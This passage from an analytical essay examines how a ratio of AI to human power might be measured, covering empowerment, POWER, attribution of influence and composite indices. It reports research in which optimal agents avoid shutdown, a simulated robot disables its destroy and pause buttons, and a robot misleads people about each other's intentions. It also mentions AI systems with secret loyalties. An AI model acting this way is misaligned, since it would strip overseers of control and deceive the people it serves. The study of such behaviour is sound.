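A company could avoid much of this by choosing a unit that suits its purpose. If it wants to know who commits its money, it should count signed contracts, perhaps weighted by value, and ignore the drafting. It could then compare the counts from year to year. But this works because the question is narrow, and there is no similar purpose for choosing a unit that covers every freedom people and AI systems have.

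### Why options don't add up across agents

Even if we had a good count of the options open to each person and each AI agent, adding the counts together, as the clock would, raises further problems. Bervoets notes that research on freedom of choice usually models individuals as choosing from sets of options. That model works for a diner with a menu, but not when one person's choice removes an option from someone else.

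If 100 people and 100 AI agents all want the last concert ticket, each of them could buy it, so the sum is 100 options for each group and the ratio is 100%. But only one purchase can happen. If the agents always respond faster, the people have no real chance of getting the ticket, yet their sum is still 100.

How often this happens affects what a rising ratio would mean. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that a group's total freedom can never rise or fall, so one member's gain is another's loss. If he is right, any growth in AI's sum reduces ours by the same amount. Carter thinks instead that the total depends on how property rights work, how scarce things are, and how far people cooperate or use up resources. The concert ticket fits Steiner's view, but a free translation service gives its users new options without obviously taking any from others, so Carter's position seems more plausible.

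The clock's inventor suggests both that the total amount of freedom is fixed and that it can grow. *Unaligned AGI & Brief History of Inequality*, another of the inventor's posts, describes inequality as the result of some agents grabbing too big a share of all freedoms. But the inventor also wants humanity's total to keep growing, which makes sense only if the total isn't fixed.

Copies of one model create a different difficulty. A thousand copies that can all draft the same letter have a thousand options if we add up their lists, but only one if we count each kind of option once. Neither count is quite right, because the copies add no variety but can send a thousand letters at once, which might overwhelm a public consultation.

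The effect on a global total would be very large. With the upper estimate of 171 million simultaneous frontier agents and a human population of 8.2 billion, the ratio of AI options to human options would be 2% if each agent had as many options as an average person, and 50% if each had 24 times as many. Nobody has measured this multiple, and the arguments about weights and units suggest that anyone who tried would probably have to make assumptions that largely determined the result. If we instead counted each kind of option once, the number of agents would hardly matter, because copies would all have the same options and most people would have many options in common.

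One limit ank suggests in *Share AI Safety Ideas* is that AI agents should never number more than half the human population or work more hours a day than people do. Half the population is about 4.1 billion, well above Li and Bye's highest figure of 1.9 billion agents. The limit on hours is much stricter, since any agent that runs around the clock would break it. Both rules are far easier to check than a sum of freedoms, but they apply equally to an agent that sorts holiday photos and one that controls a power station.

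## Formal measures of the power to reach goals

Researchers who design AI agents also need to compare how much an agent can do in different situations. Unlike the philosophers who tried to count freedoms, they often work with small artificial worlds in which they know every possible state and what each action does. This lets them define exactly how much difference an agent's actions make, or how well the agent could pursue various goals. Three of their measures could replace a raw count of options in an AI-to-human ratio.

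### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a general-purpose goal that would help any animal or robot survive. They observed that a bacterium has more options when it has sugar, a chimpanzee when it has status, and a person when they have money. They didn't want to measure options by counting an agent's possible actions, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

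They therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent puts information in through its actions and gets some of it back later through its sensors. Empowerment is the largest amount that can get through:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the agent's sensor readings afterwards, and I(A; S) is how many bits of information S gives about A. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all probability distributions from which the actions could be drawn.

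A light switch that always works gives an agent one bit of empowerment, because the lamp shows which way the agent set the switch. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the switch has no effect on the lamp, empowerment is zero.

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on an open floor of square tiles can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions. In three steps it has 125 possible sequences of actions, but many end on the same tile, so it can reach only 25 tiles. Its empowerment is log2(25), or 4.6 bits. In a corner it could reach only ten tiles, for 3.3 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, explain that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, so it includes unused power.

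Merging actions that have the same result removes some of the near-duplicates that distort a simple count, but someone has to decide which results are the same. Klyubin and colleagues treat results as the same if the agent's own sensors register no difference between them. Turning a page with the left or right hand counts as one option if the agent perceives only the page, but as two if it also feels its hands. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by adding a term to the formula that selects which parts of the future state to measure.

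A comparison between AI systems and people would depend heavily on what their sensors are taken to record. A chatbot that could only refuse, but in a thousand different wordings, would have about 10 bits of empowerment if its sensors recorded the text, and none if they recorded only whether it had refused.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two control panels for a person who might have any of four goals. The first has seven working switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives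 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. The first panel scores higher on empowerment, although the person can't achieve any of their goals with it.

### POWER

One way to bring goals in is to ask how well an agent could do at a wide range of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER that does this. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for being in each state of the world. For each goal, they work out the highest total reward an ideal agent could collect from its current state, and then they average over many goals:

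POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Each extra state adds less POWER than the one before, because an agent that already has 30 states to choose from can usually find one with a reward close to 1.

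These numbers depend on which goals are averaged. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in a terminal state, which an agent can never leave, that state has the most POWER. Their main results therefore concern rankings. They take any set of goals and shuffle which state gets which reward. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus some others, at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. This supports saying that the first state usually gives more power, but not that it gives 50% more.

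They used the measure to prove that, in many simple worlds, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say that no one yet has a formal understanding of when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### A measure of human power

POWER assumes an ideal agent, and people often fail to get things that were within their reach. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure that allows for this. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried. They then add up over all the goals:

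individual power = log2 (sum of V^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, usually 2, and makes reliable success count for more than a gamble. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever one they choose has log2(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. A person who is sure to achieve any one of k goals they choose has log2(k) bits, the same as their empowerment if each goal is a separate outcome.

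In one example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons for choosing between them. If the robot has labelled the buttons and committed to obeying them, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person can only guess and has −1 bit, which is less than the 0 bits they would have if the robot did task A without asking. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without the labels, because the button determines the task either way.

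The measure also allows for people's mistakes. A person with a fixed tendency to err is more likely to choose wrongly when there are more options. The table uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with a moderate tendency to err (their rationality parameter set to 3).

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one wanted | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
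| 19 | 53% | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

Individual power peaks at about 19 options, and a person with 100 options has less power than a person with five. An AI that tried to maximise empowerment would keep adding options beyond that point.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham's 2026 successor to this paper, derives a nearly identical formula from axioms. One axiom says that if a person faces two situations that don't affect each other, their power in both together should be the sum of their power in each. This is the argument for using a logarithm. A person with one light switch can bring about two states, which is one bit of power, and a person with five switches can bring about 32 states, which is five bits.

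### Adding up power across people and time

To combine many people's power into one number, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* borrows an axiom from welfare economics. Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, provided that the weaker person doesn't end up ahead. Together with the other axioms, this leads to:

aggregate power = −log2 (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

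The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours the weak. With ξ = 1, two people who have 6 bits between them give these totals:

| Stronger person | Weaker person | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 1.7 |
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2.0 |

The aggregate rises because the weakest person contributes most to the sum inside the logarithm. The transfer is equal only when measured in bits. From the first row to the second, the stronger person's available outcomes fall from 32 to 16, while the weaker person's rise from two to four.

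The formula also gives limited protection to a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, if someone drops from 1 bit to none, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for the loss, but large enough gains to two others can. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

To combine power over time, the 2026 version uses a similar formula:

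long-term power = −log2 E[(sum of γ^t × 2^(−η × aggregate power at time t))^ρ]

E is an average over possible futures, and γ makes later times count for less. The parameter η (eta) gives extra weight to the times when people have least power, so a steady 3 bits scores higher than alternating between 5 bits and 1. The last parameter, ρ (rho), penalises uncertainty about the future. Setting each parameter is a value judgement, and two governments with the same data could reasonably choose different values.

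The aggregate would also work poorly as a statistic for a whole society. It falls as the population grows and can become negative, which makes no sense in an AI-to-human ratio. If all 8.2 billion people had 5 bits each, for example, the aggregate would be about −28 bits. An analyst could fix this by adding back the logarithm of the population, which would give 5 bits again.

Voting is a harder case. In a close election between two candidates, each candidate has about a 50% chance of winning whatever any one voter does, so with ζ = 2 a voter has log2(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit of power over the result. If the government rigs the election so that one candidate is certain to win, every voter's power by this measure rises to 0 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions an alternative that would avoid this result: measuring what groups can achieve together. The electorate as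 a whole can choose either candidate in the fair election, so it has 1 bit of power there and 0 bits in the rigged one.

### What an AI did when it pursued human power

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a particular square but couldn't open the locked door in the way. The robot didn't know which square it was and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would probably walk towards each square, and then learned by trial and error which of its actions increased the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

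This result is encouraging, but it comes from one layout with one person, so it didn't test the rules for sharing power between people. The 2026 paper works out mathematically what a robot would do in several simple situations, but reports no new simulations. For example, a robot instructed by a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time would ask for one confirmation before acting.

Other results are less reassuring. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, it disabled the pause button too if the person was likely to press it more than about once in 11 steps. People's measured power can therefore rise even as they lose the ability to switch off the AI.

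Heitzig and Potham also describe a case in which the robot would mislead people. Two people each do best by cooperating if they expect the other not to. When both hold correct beliefs, one cooperates and has a 1/3 chance of success, while the other takes advantage and is certain to succeed. If the robot makes each believe that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. The robot prefers this because it helps the person who would otherwise have a 1/3 chance.

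In the example most relevant to an AI-to-human ratio, a robot can open boxes of switches and hand the switches to a person. Each switch controls a separate feature of the world, but fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over at once and keeps the rest, since handing over switches the person can't use would only delay opening the next box. If each box holds three switches, one of them readable, then after five boxes the person has five switches and the robot has ten. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains twice as much without aiming to.

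### The same gap in different units

Ten switches can produce 1,024 states, and five can produce 32. The size of the AI-to-human ratio depends on the measure:

| Measure | Robot | Person | AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 1,024 | 32 | 3,200% |
| Bits | 10 | 5 | 200% |
| POWER, rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 103% |
| POWER, each state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 1, otherwise 0 | 0.641 | 0.032 | about 2,000% |

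The table's POWER values rest on the assumption that each of them can reach any of their states in one step and stay there. The last two rows differ only in the goals. The robot's extra options hardly help it when many states are nearly as good as the best, but they help it greatly when almost every state is worthless.

The choice of unit would also determine when an alarm set at 50% went off. If the person can reach 32 states, an alarm based on the number of states would go off when the AI could reach 16. An alarm based on bits would go off at 2.5 bits, or about six states. An alarm based on POWER, with evenly spread rewards, would go off even if the AI were permanently shut down, because an agent stuck in a single state has a POWER of 1/2, which is 52% of the person's 0.970.

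The gap between counts and bits also widens as the numbers grow. A ratio of 50% in bits means the AI can reach the square root of the number of states people can reach. If people could reach a million states, an alarm set at 50% in bits would sound when the AI could reach 1,000, or 0.1% of the human number. A 50% threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the unit is specified.

Both units are valid. Bits suit the switches because ten separate switches are twice as many as five. A count may be more natural for a shopper choosing one item from 1,024, since the items aren't combinations of independent choices. An analyst could also report differences in bits instead of ratios. A 5-bit difference, such as the robot's lead over the person, always corresponds to 32 times as many states.

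Even if researchers agreed on bits as the unit, they would still have to choose between measures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 simple random environments of 50 states each and scored each state by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The two scores ranked about four in five pairs of states in the same order. The environments had no useless switches or scrambled controls, so the disagreement could be much greater in practice.

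### Could anyone compute these for a society?

Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a model of the world, a set of possible goals, and a forecast of how people would behave when pursuing each goal. POWER needs the first two, and empowerment needs a model of the world and a choice of sensors.

The size of the model is already a serious obstacle. A model of a town that recorded only one yes-or-no fact about each of 1,000 households would have 2^1,000 possible states, a number with more than 300 digits. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the quantity behind empowerment "notoriously expensive to compute" and notes that researchers usually approximate it. Heitzig and Potham calculate their measure exactly only in small worlds. For larger ones, they propose training neural networks to estimate it, but they are unsure whether the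 second stage of training would converge.

More computing power wouldn't solve the problem of choosing goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that listing some goals in many more variations than others can distort the result. If "paint the house" appeared once for each of 1,024 colours, anyone with a free choice of paint would gain up to 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the world a possible goal, which removes the need for a list, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

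Forecasts of behaviour matter just as much. In the menu example, 100 options are worth 1.5 bits to a person who makes mistakes and 6.6 bits to one who doesn't, so a model that overestimated people's judgement would greatly overstate their power. The 2026 paper mentions the risk of "wishful thinking" from convenient but inaccurate models. To produce a ratio, an analyst would also have to repeat the measurement for AI systems and choose goals for them that made the human and AI results comparable, but there is no agreed list of the goals an AI system might have.

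It is more realistic to measure how well people do with one particular system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a score that an operator could calculate from records of users' sessions, if someone had labelled what each user wanted and which goals each session met. The score is a minimum for how much a session reveals about the user's goal:

minimum = p × log2(p/q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

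Here p is the fraction of sessions in which users got what they wanted, and q is the average fraction of the listed goals that a session met, whether or not the user wanted them. With four possible goals and one met per session, q is 25%. The minimum is then 1.37 bits out of a possible 2 if users succeed 90% of the time, and 0.21 bits if they succeed half the time.

The score can be high even when users fail, because a session that consistently fails to meet a goal still reveals it. If users never got what they wanted, the minimum would be 0.42 bits, twice as high as when half of them succeeded, so an operator would do better to watch the success rate as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the score for monitoring, and warn that rewarding a system for a high score would corrupt the measurement. The score also doesn't measure the AI system's power, so it can supply only part of the human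 side of a ratio.

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for an AI to pursue, not as a public statistic. The 2026 version also suggests using it to limit what an AI may do while it helps someone with another task. An objective only has to rank the AI's possible actions, and some errors don't affect the ranking. For example, if a faulty model halved every estimated chance of success, everyone's power would fall by 2 bits with ζ = 2, and the AI would still choose the same action. But if the same fault affected both sides of a published ratio, 10 bits for AI and 5 for people would become 8 and 3, and the ratio would rise from 200% to 267% without any real change in power.

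## Attributing influence and combining the measures into one number

To turn separate measurements into one AI-to-human ratio, an analyst has to decide whether each effect counts as the AI's influence or as that of the people who built, own or instruct it (attribution), and then combine the results from different domains. Different reasonable choices at either step can produce ratios on opposite sides of a threshold from the same data.

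### Testing who made the difference

One test of influence is to ask what would have changed the result. If an AI system with different dispositions, meaning tendencies to choose some things over others, would have produced a different outcome, the AI had some influence. The same test works for people. Suppose a charity uses AI for four jobs:

| What the AI does | If the AI's dispositions changed | If the person's wishes changed |
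|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier the exact sum the treasurer names | Same payment, as long as the AI obeys | Different payment |
| Hires a caterer for an event on a $5,000 budget | Perhaps a different caterer | Different event, or none |
| Recommends which grant applications to fund, and staff nearly always agree | Different grants | Little change unless staff start checking |
| Invests the charity's $10 million endowment | Different investments | No change until the trustees step in |

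If we allow every imaginable disposition, the AI has influence over every payment, even the simple one, because an AI that refused to pay anyone would change the outcome. It makes more sense to consider only the systems that the charity might realistically have used. If those systems would all have sent the same sum, the treasurer alone determined the payment.

The charity could test the catering case by giving two models the same instructions. Suppose the models choose different caterers for 30 of 100 events, and having a different employee write the instructions changes the choice for 80. The two effects add up to 110% because some choices depend on both the model and the employee.

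For the endowment, the answer depends on how long we wait. A change in the trustees' wishes will alter the investments within weeks if they read a monthly report and can withdraw the money at any time, but not if a contract ties up the money for ten years.

The test also can't separate an AI's influence from its developer's. A company that trained its model to favour certain funds would change the investments of every charity that used the model. An analyst could credit this effect to the AI, the company or both.

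### Advice that people nearly always follow

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of its influence. Suppose the charity's staff accept the AI's recommendation on 98 of 100 grant applications, but would have made the same decision on 85 of those 98 without any advice. The AI's share is 98% if we count accepted recommendations, but only 13% if we count changed decisions.

The AI could still have changed many more. In the model from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a person follows the AI adviser in a fraction ε of cases and acts independently in the rest. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move events from what the person would have done alone, and in a single round this can't exceed ε. If the charity's staff behave like this, they agree with the AI whenever they follow it and in 85% of the other cases:

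ε + 0.85 × (1 − ε) = 0.98

This gives an ε of about 87%. The AI changed 13% of the decisions, but it could have changed up to 87% by giving different advice.

In the model, reliance also grows with use:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, ε rises from zero to 60% in ten rounds and levels off at 83%. An adviser can build this reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a count of changed decisions would stay at zero while the adviser's power grew. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

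Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to calculate the human share of a joint result:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, Y is the machine's recommendation, and H is uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the recommendation. If a machine recommends approval half the time and a person follows 90% of its approvals and 90% of its rejections, the person's share is 47%. If the person follows 99% of each, the share drops to 8%.

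Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon system whose operator makes the final decision on every target. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, a rational operator's share falls below 20%. With a machine three times as good, the share is usually under 10%, but it rises to between 40% and 50% if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has a reason to depart from the recommendation. However, the formula doesn't distinguish judgement from noise, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%.

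### Decisions that need both a person and an AI

Suppose a bank makes a loan only if a loan officer and an AI system both approve it, and both do. Either could have stopped the loan, so each has a full effect of 100% and the total is 200%.

Epidemiologists often meet this problem, because many diseases need several causes at once. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, illustrate it with a lamp that needs five things to light, including a bulb, a switch and a power source. The lamp won't light if any one is missing, so the five together have "500% causality". They argue that it isn't useful to divide an outcome among causes that all had to be present.

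An AI-to-human ratio needs some division, and there are at least three candidates:

| Rule | AI | Loan officer | AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect of each | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Legal responsibility | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Full effects and equal splits give the same ratio for this loan, but not for the whole bank. If officers decide 60 of every 100 loans alone and share the other 40 with the AI, full effects give the AI 40 and people 100, a ratio of 40%. Equal splits give 20 and 80, a ratio of 25%. An equal split is also easy to manipulate. If the bank required a second officer's approval, the AI's part of each shared loan would fall from a half to a third, even if the new officer approved every loan without reading the file.

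Counting full effects doesn't work when the officer and the AI both refuse a loan, because neither could have changed the result alone and each would get zero. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure that avoids this by giving each party 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make that party's choice decisive. When both approve, N is zero and each gets 100%. When both refuse, N is one and each gets 50%.

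Measuring influence by whose choices explain the differences between outcomes can miss a party's power to change those outcomes. If the officer approves every application and the AI refuses 40% of them, the AI accounts for all the variation, but the officer could still stop any loan. Wensink and colleagues give a medical parallel, phenylketonuria, which harms people who have a certain mutation and eat a certain amino acid. Ordinary diets all contain the amino acid, so genes explain who gets the disease, yet doctors treat it by changing the diet.

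A more faithful method puts joint causes in their own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of causes acting together, and the weights add up to exactly 100%. The bank could similarly report that people decided 60% of its loans alone and 40% jointly with AI. But a ratio of AI to human influence would still require dividing the 40% between them.

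Legal rules avoid dividing influence between humans and AI by assigning the AI's part to a person or company. A model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This applies even if the outcome was unexpected. Explanatory text from the United Nations acknowledges that it may be difficult to trace an autonomous system's output to a particular party's will. The rule establishes who is bound by a contract, which the parties need to know even when nobody can trace the output.

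Courts can also split responsibility between several parties. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver was looking for his dropped phone when his car ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict despite Tesla's argument that the driver was solely to blame. The software itself received no share, so a ratio based on legal responsibility would stay at zero however much AI systems did.

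Blame can also depend on knowledge in a way that influence doesn't. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reasonably divides blame partly according to what each party could know. But a purchasing system could bankrupt a supplier without having any information about the supplier's finances.

### A few people who control many AI systems

Attribution matters most when a small group directs many AI systems. Suppose people working without AI have 40 units of influence, AI systems carrying out the instructions of ten executives have 50, and AI systems acting at their own discretion have 10.

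| Who gets the credit | AI | People | AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever does the work | 60 | 40 | 150% |
| Whoever gives the instructions | 10 | 90 | 11% |

Both ratios would stay the same if the 50 units belonged to billions of ordinary users instead of ten executives. A rule that credits the instructor could therefore put the human share of all influence at 90% even when ten people hold most of it.

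80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why AI might produce such a situation. Large projects have always required persuading many people to work on them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. A small group with a large AI workforce could do without most of these people. Power is fairly dispersed today, since no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. It might stay dispersed if competition gives everyone access to capable models.

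Even an analyst who knew who had given every instruction would misattribute influence in some cases. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but advance the interests of another person or group. If a government used such systems, an analyst relying on the instructions alone would credit its officials with influence that belonged to someone else.

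Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for an extreme case: AI enables one or a few actors to gain power, they use it to disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. They report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That share doesn't meet any of the conditions by itself, but it would matter a great deal to anyone tracking the first. A ratio that credited computing power to its owners would count all of it as human influence.

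Reporting three amounts instead of two would help. In the example, AI systems acting at their own discretion have 10 units, the ten executives have 50 through their AI systems, and everyone else has 40. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which combines individual people's power into a total that favours the weakest, doesn't provide this breakdown. It also leaves for future work people's ability to influence one another's power.

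*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and a subset of AI systems. An AI system qualifies if others have to adjust their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. A system that freezes bank accounts on suspicion of fraud would probably qualify, but a spelling checker wouldn't. Analysts can use these criteria to decide which systems to count on the AI side of the ratio, but the criteria don't settle how much of the fraud system's influence to attribute to the bank that chose its settings.

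### How the AI Power Disparity Index would work

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim and colleagues (2025), focuses on human groups, starting with the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society (which includes the general public). It treats AI as something these groups build, buy and use, so the index wouldn't detect an AI system gaining influence of its own.

Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two actors and describe each relation along six dimensions. For a technology company's power over a government, these would be:

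- **Bases:** the resources the company can draw on, such as money and expertise.
- **Means:** how it uses them, for example by lobbying.
- **Scope:** which government actions it can affect.
- **Degree:** how much it changes the probability of those actions. If lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 50%, the degree is 20 percentage points.
- **Cost to the company** of exerting the influence.
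- **Cost to the government** of complying.

Four groups have 12 one-way relations, so at six entries each, a complete description would have 72 entries. Kim and colleagues consider it futile to look for a single absolute measure of an actor's total power, since strong bases in one relation may not be comparable with effective means in another. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation, and a written report to explain them. Some disparities are desirable, so the goal is not to bring them all to zero. A government, for example, should arguably have more power over regulation than a company has.

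The index has no data yet. It would be a composite index, which weights and combines several measures into one number or a set of numbers. A standard handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists ten steps for building one, and the 2025 paper concentrates on the first, a theoretical framework. Later steps include choosing data, filling gaps in it, converting measures to a common scale, setting weights and testing how much the result depends on these choices.

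To choose the groups and indicators, Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers stabilise. Anonymity is especially useful here, because representatives of the public might otherwise defer to technology companies and professors. But the experts could all settle on a poor proxy, such as counting a company's press releases to measure its influence over the political agenda.

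### Three ways to combine 1%, 4% and 50%

Suppose analysts have settled every question of attribution and find that AI accounts for 1% of binding decisions, 4% of income and 50% of what people read. Suppose also that a government has promised to act when AI's combined share passes 10%.

| Rule | Combined AI share | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 6% | No |
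| Maximum | 50% | Yes |

The arithmetic mean adds the three shares and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so a small share lowers it sharply. If AI made no binding decisions, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other two shares were.

The geometric mean also depends on whether we combine AI's shares or people's. People hold 99%, 96% and 50% in the three domains. The geometric mean of these is 78%, which leaves AI with 22% instead of 6%, so the trigger fires after all. The arithmetic mean gives AI 18% whichever shares we use, but the result changes if we average ratios instead. The three AI-to-human ratios are about 1%, 4% and 100%, and their mean is 35%, which is equivalent to an AI share of 26%.

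The best rule for combining the domains depends on how they affect one another. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people who keep their influence in one domain can use it to correct the others. If so, the danger is greatest when AI's share is high in every domain, which is a reason to use the geometric mean of AI's shares. But in some cases, control of a single domain might be dangerous enough. An AI system that commanded all of a country's weapons wouldn't need a large share of the country's income to be dangerous, and only the maximum of AI's shares would fully reflect that danger.

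### Weights, double counting and missing domains

Equal weights are a choice too. Suppose one panel of experts gives reading a weight of 10%, another gives it 20%, and both divide the rest equally between decisions and income. The first panel's arithmetic mean is 7% and the second's is 12%, so they disagree about whether the trigger has fired even though they accept the same measurements. Publishing the result for a range of weights would at least show how much it depends on that choice.

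Double counting gives extra weight to whatever is easiest to measure. AI chips earn income, and the income buys more chips, so one expansion of data centres can raise several measures at once. Suppose AI has 20% of computing power and makes 2% of decisions, for a mean of 11%. If analysts add AI's shares of income and investment, also 20% each, the mean rises to 15.5% even though nothing in the world has changed. They could prevent this by averaging the three economic measures first, then averaging the result with the share of decisions, which gives 11% again. Dropping two of the three would lose information, because falling prices can keep AI's income low while its computing power grows.

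Measuring AI's share of influence separately in each domain can also miss connections between domains. If copies of one model both choose what people read and vote as a bloc on the boards that regulate publishers, their joint influence may be greater than either share reflects.

Missing domains are harder to correct for. Armed forces are unlikely to publish AI's share of their decisions, but leaving those decisions out of an arithmetic mean is equivalent to assuming that AI's share of them equals the average of the other domains. If we added military decisions to the three original domains and knew nothing about AI's share of them, the arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The geometric mean could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, so even with that rule we could no longer be sure that the trigger shouldn't fire.

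Instead of using a formula, an analyst could give human agency a single overall score, like the 0-to-1 scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. That scale is uncalibrated and has no threshold, and the paper does not resolve how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has moderate influence, or one where half the people have a great deal and the other half have none.

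### One number or a dashboard

The alternative is a dashboard that publishes each measure separately, with its own unit and margin of error. Suppose AI's share of binding decisions rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%, while its share of what people read falls from 50% to 40%. The arithmetic mean would not change, but a dashboard would show both changes, and officials could respond to the one that worried them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly describes human survival, the capacity of civilisation and human agency separately, without assuming a common scale.

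The usual argument for combining the measures is that a single number is easier to act on. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, and to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. Both became influential partly because they reduce a complicated subject to one figure that people can compare across places and years. With a dashboard of 20 measures, each side in a dispute can also cite the one that suits it.

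Any decision to act combines the measures somehow. A government that promised to intervene when any measure passed 10% would, in effect, be using their maximum. Without such a promise, officials would have to weigh the measures at the time, perhaps under pressure from the companies involved. That is a good reason to agree on a rule in advance, but the rule doesn't have to be an average. A government could commit to act if AI's share of binding decisions passed 10%, or if its shares of income and reading both passed 30%. This rule would be as definite as a threshold for a single index, and everyone could see which measures had triggered it.

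## How a numeric trigger would work, and how existing ones have fared

A rule such as "act if AI's share of binding decisions passes 10%" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who counts the decisions or what anyone must do at 11%. A complete trigger rule has seven parts: the quantity measured, who reports it, who checks the report, the level that triggers action, the action required, who must take it, and how the action ends.

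### A trigger for one benefits agency

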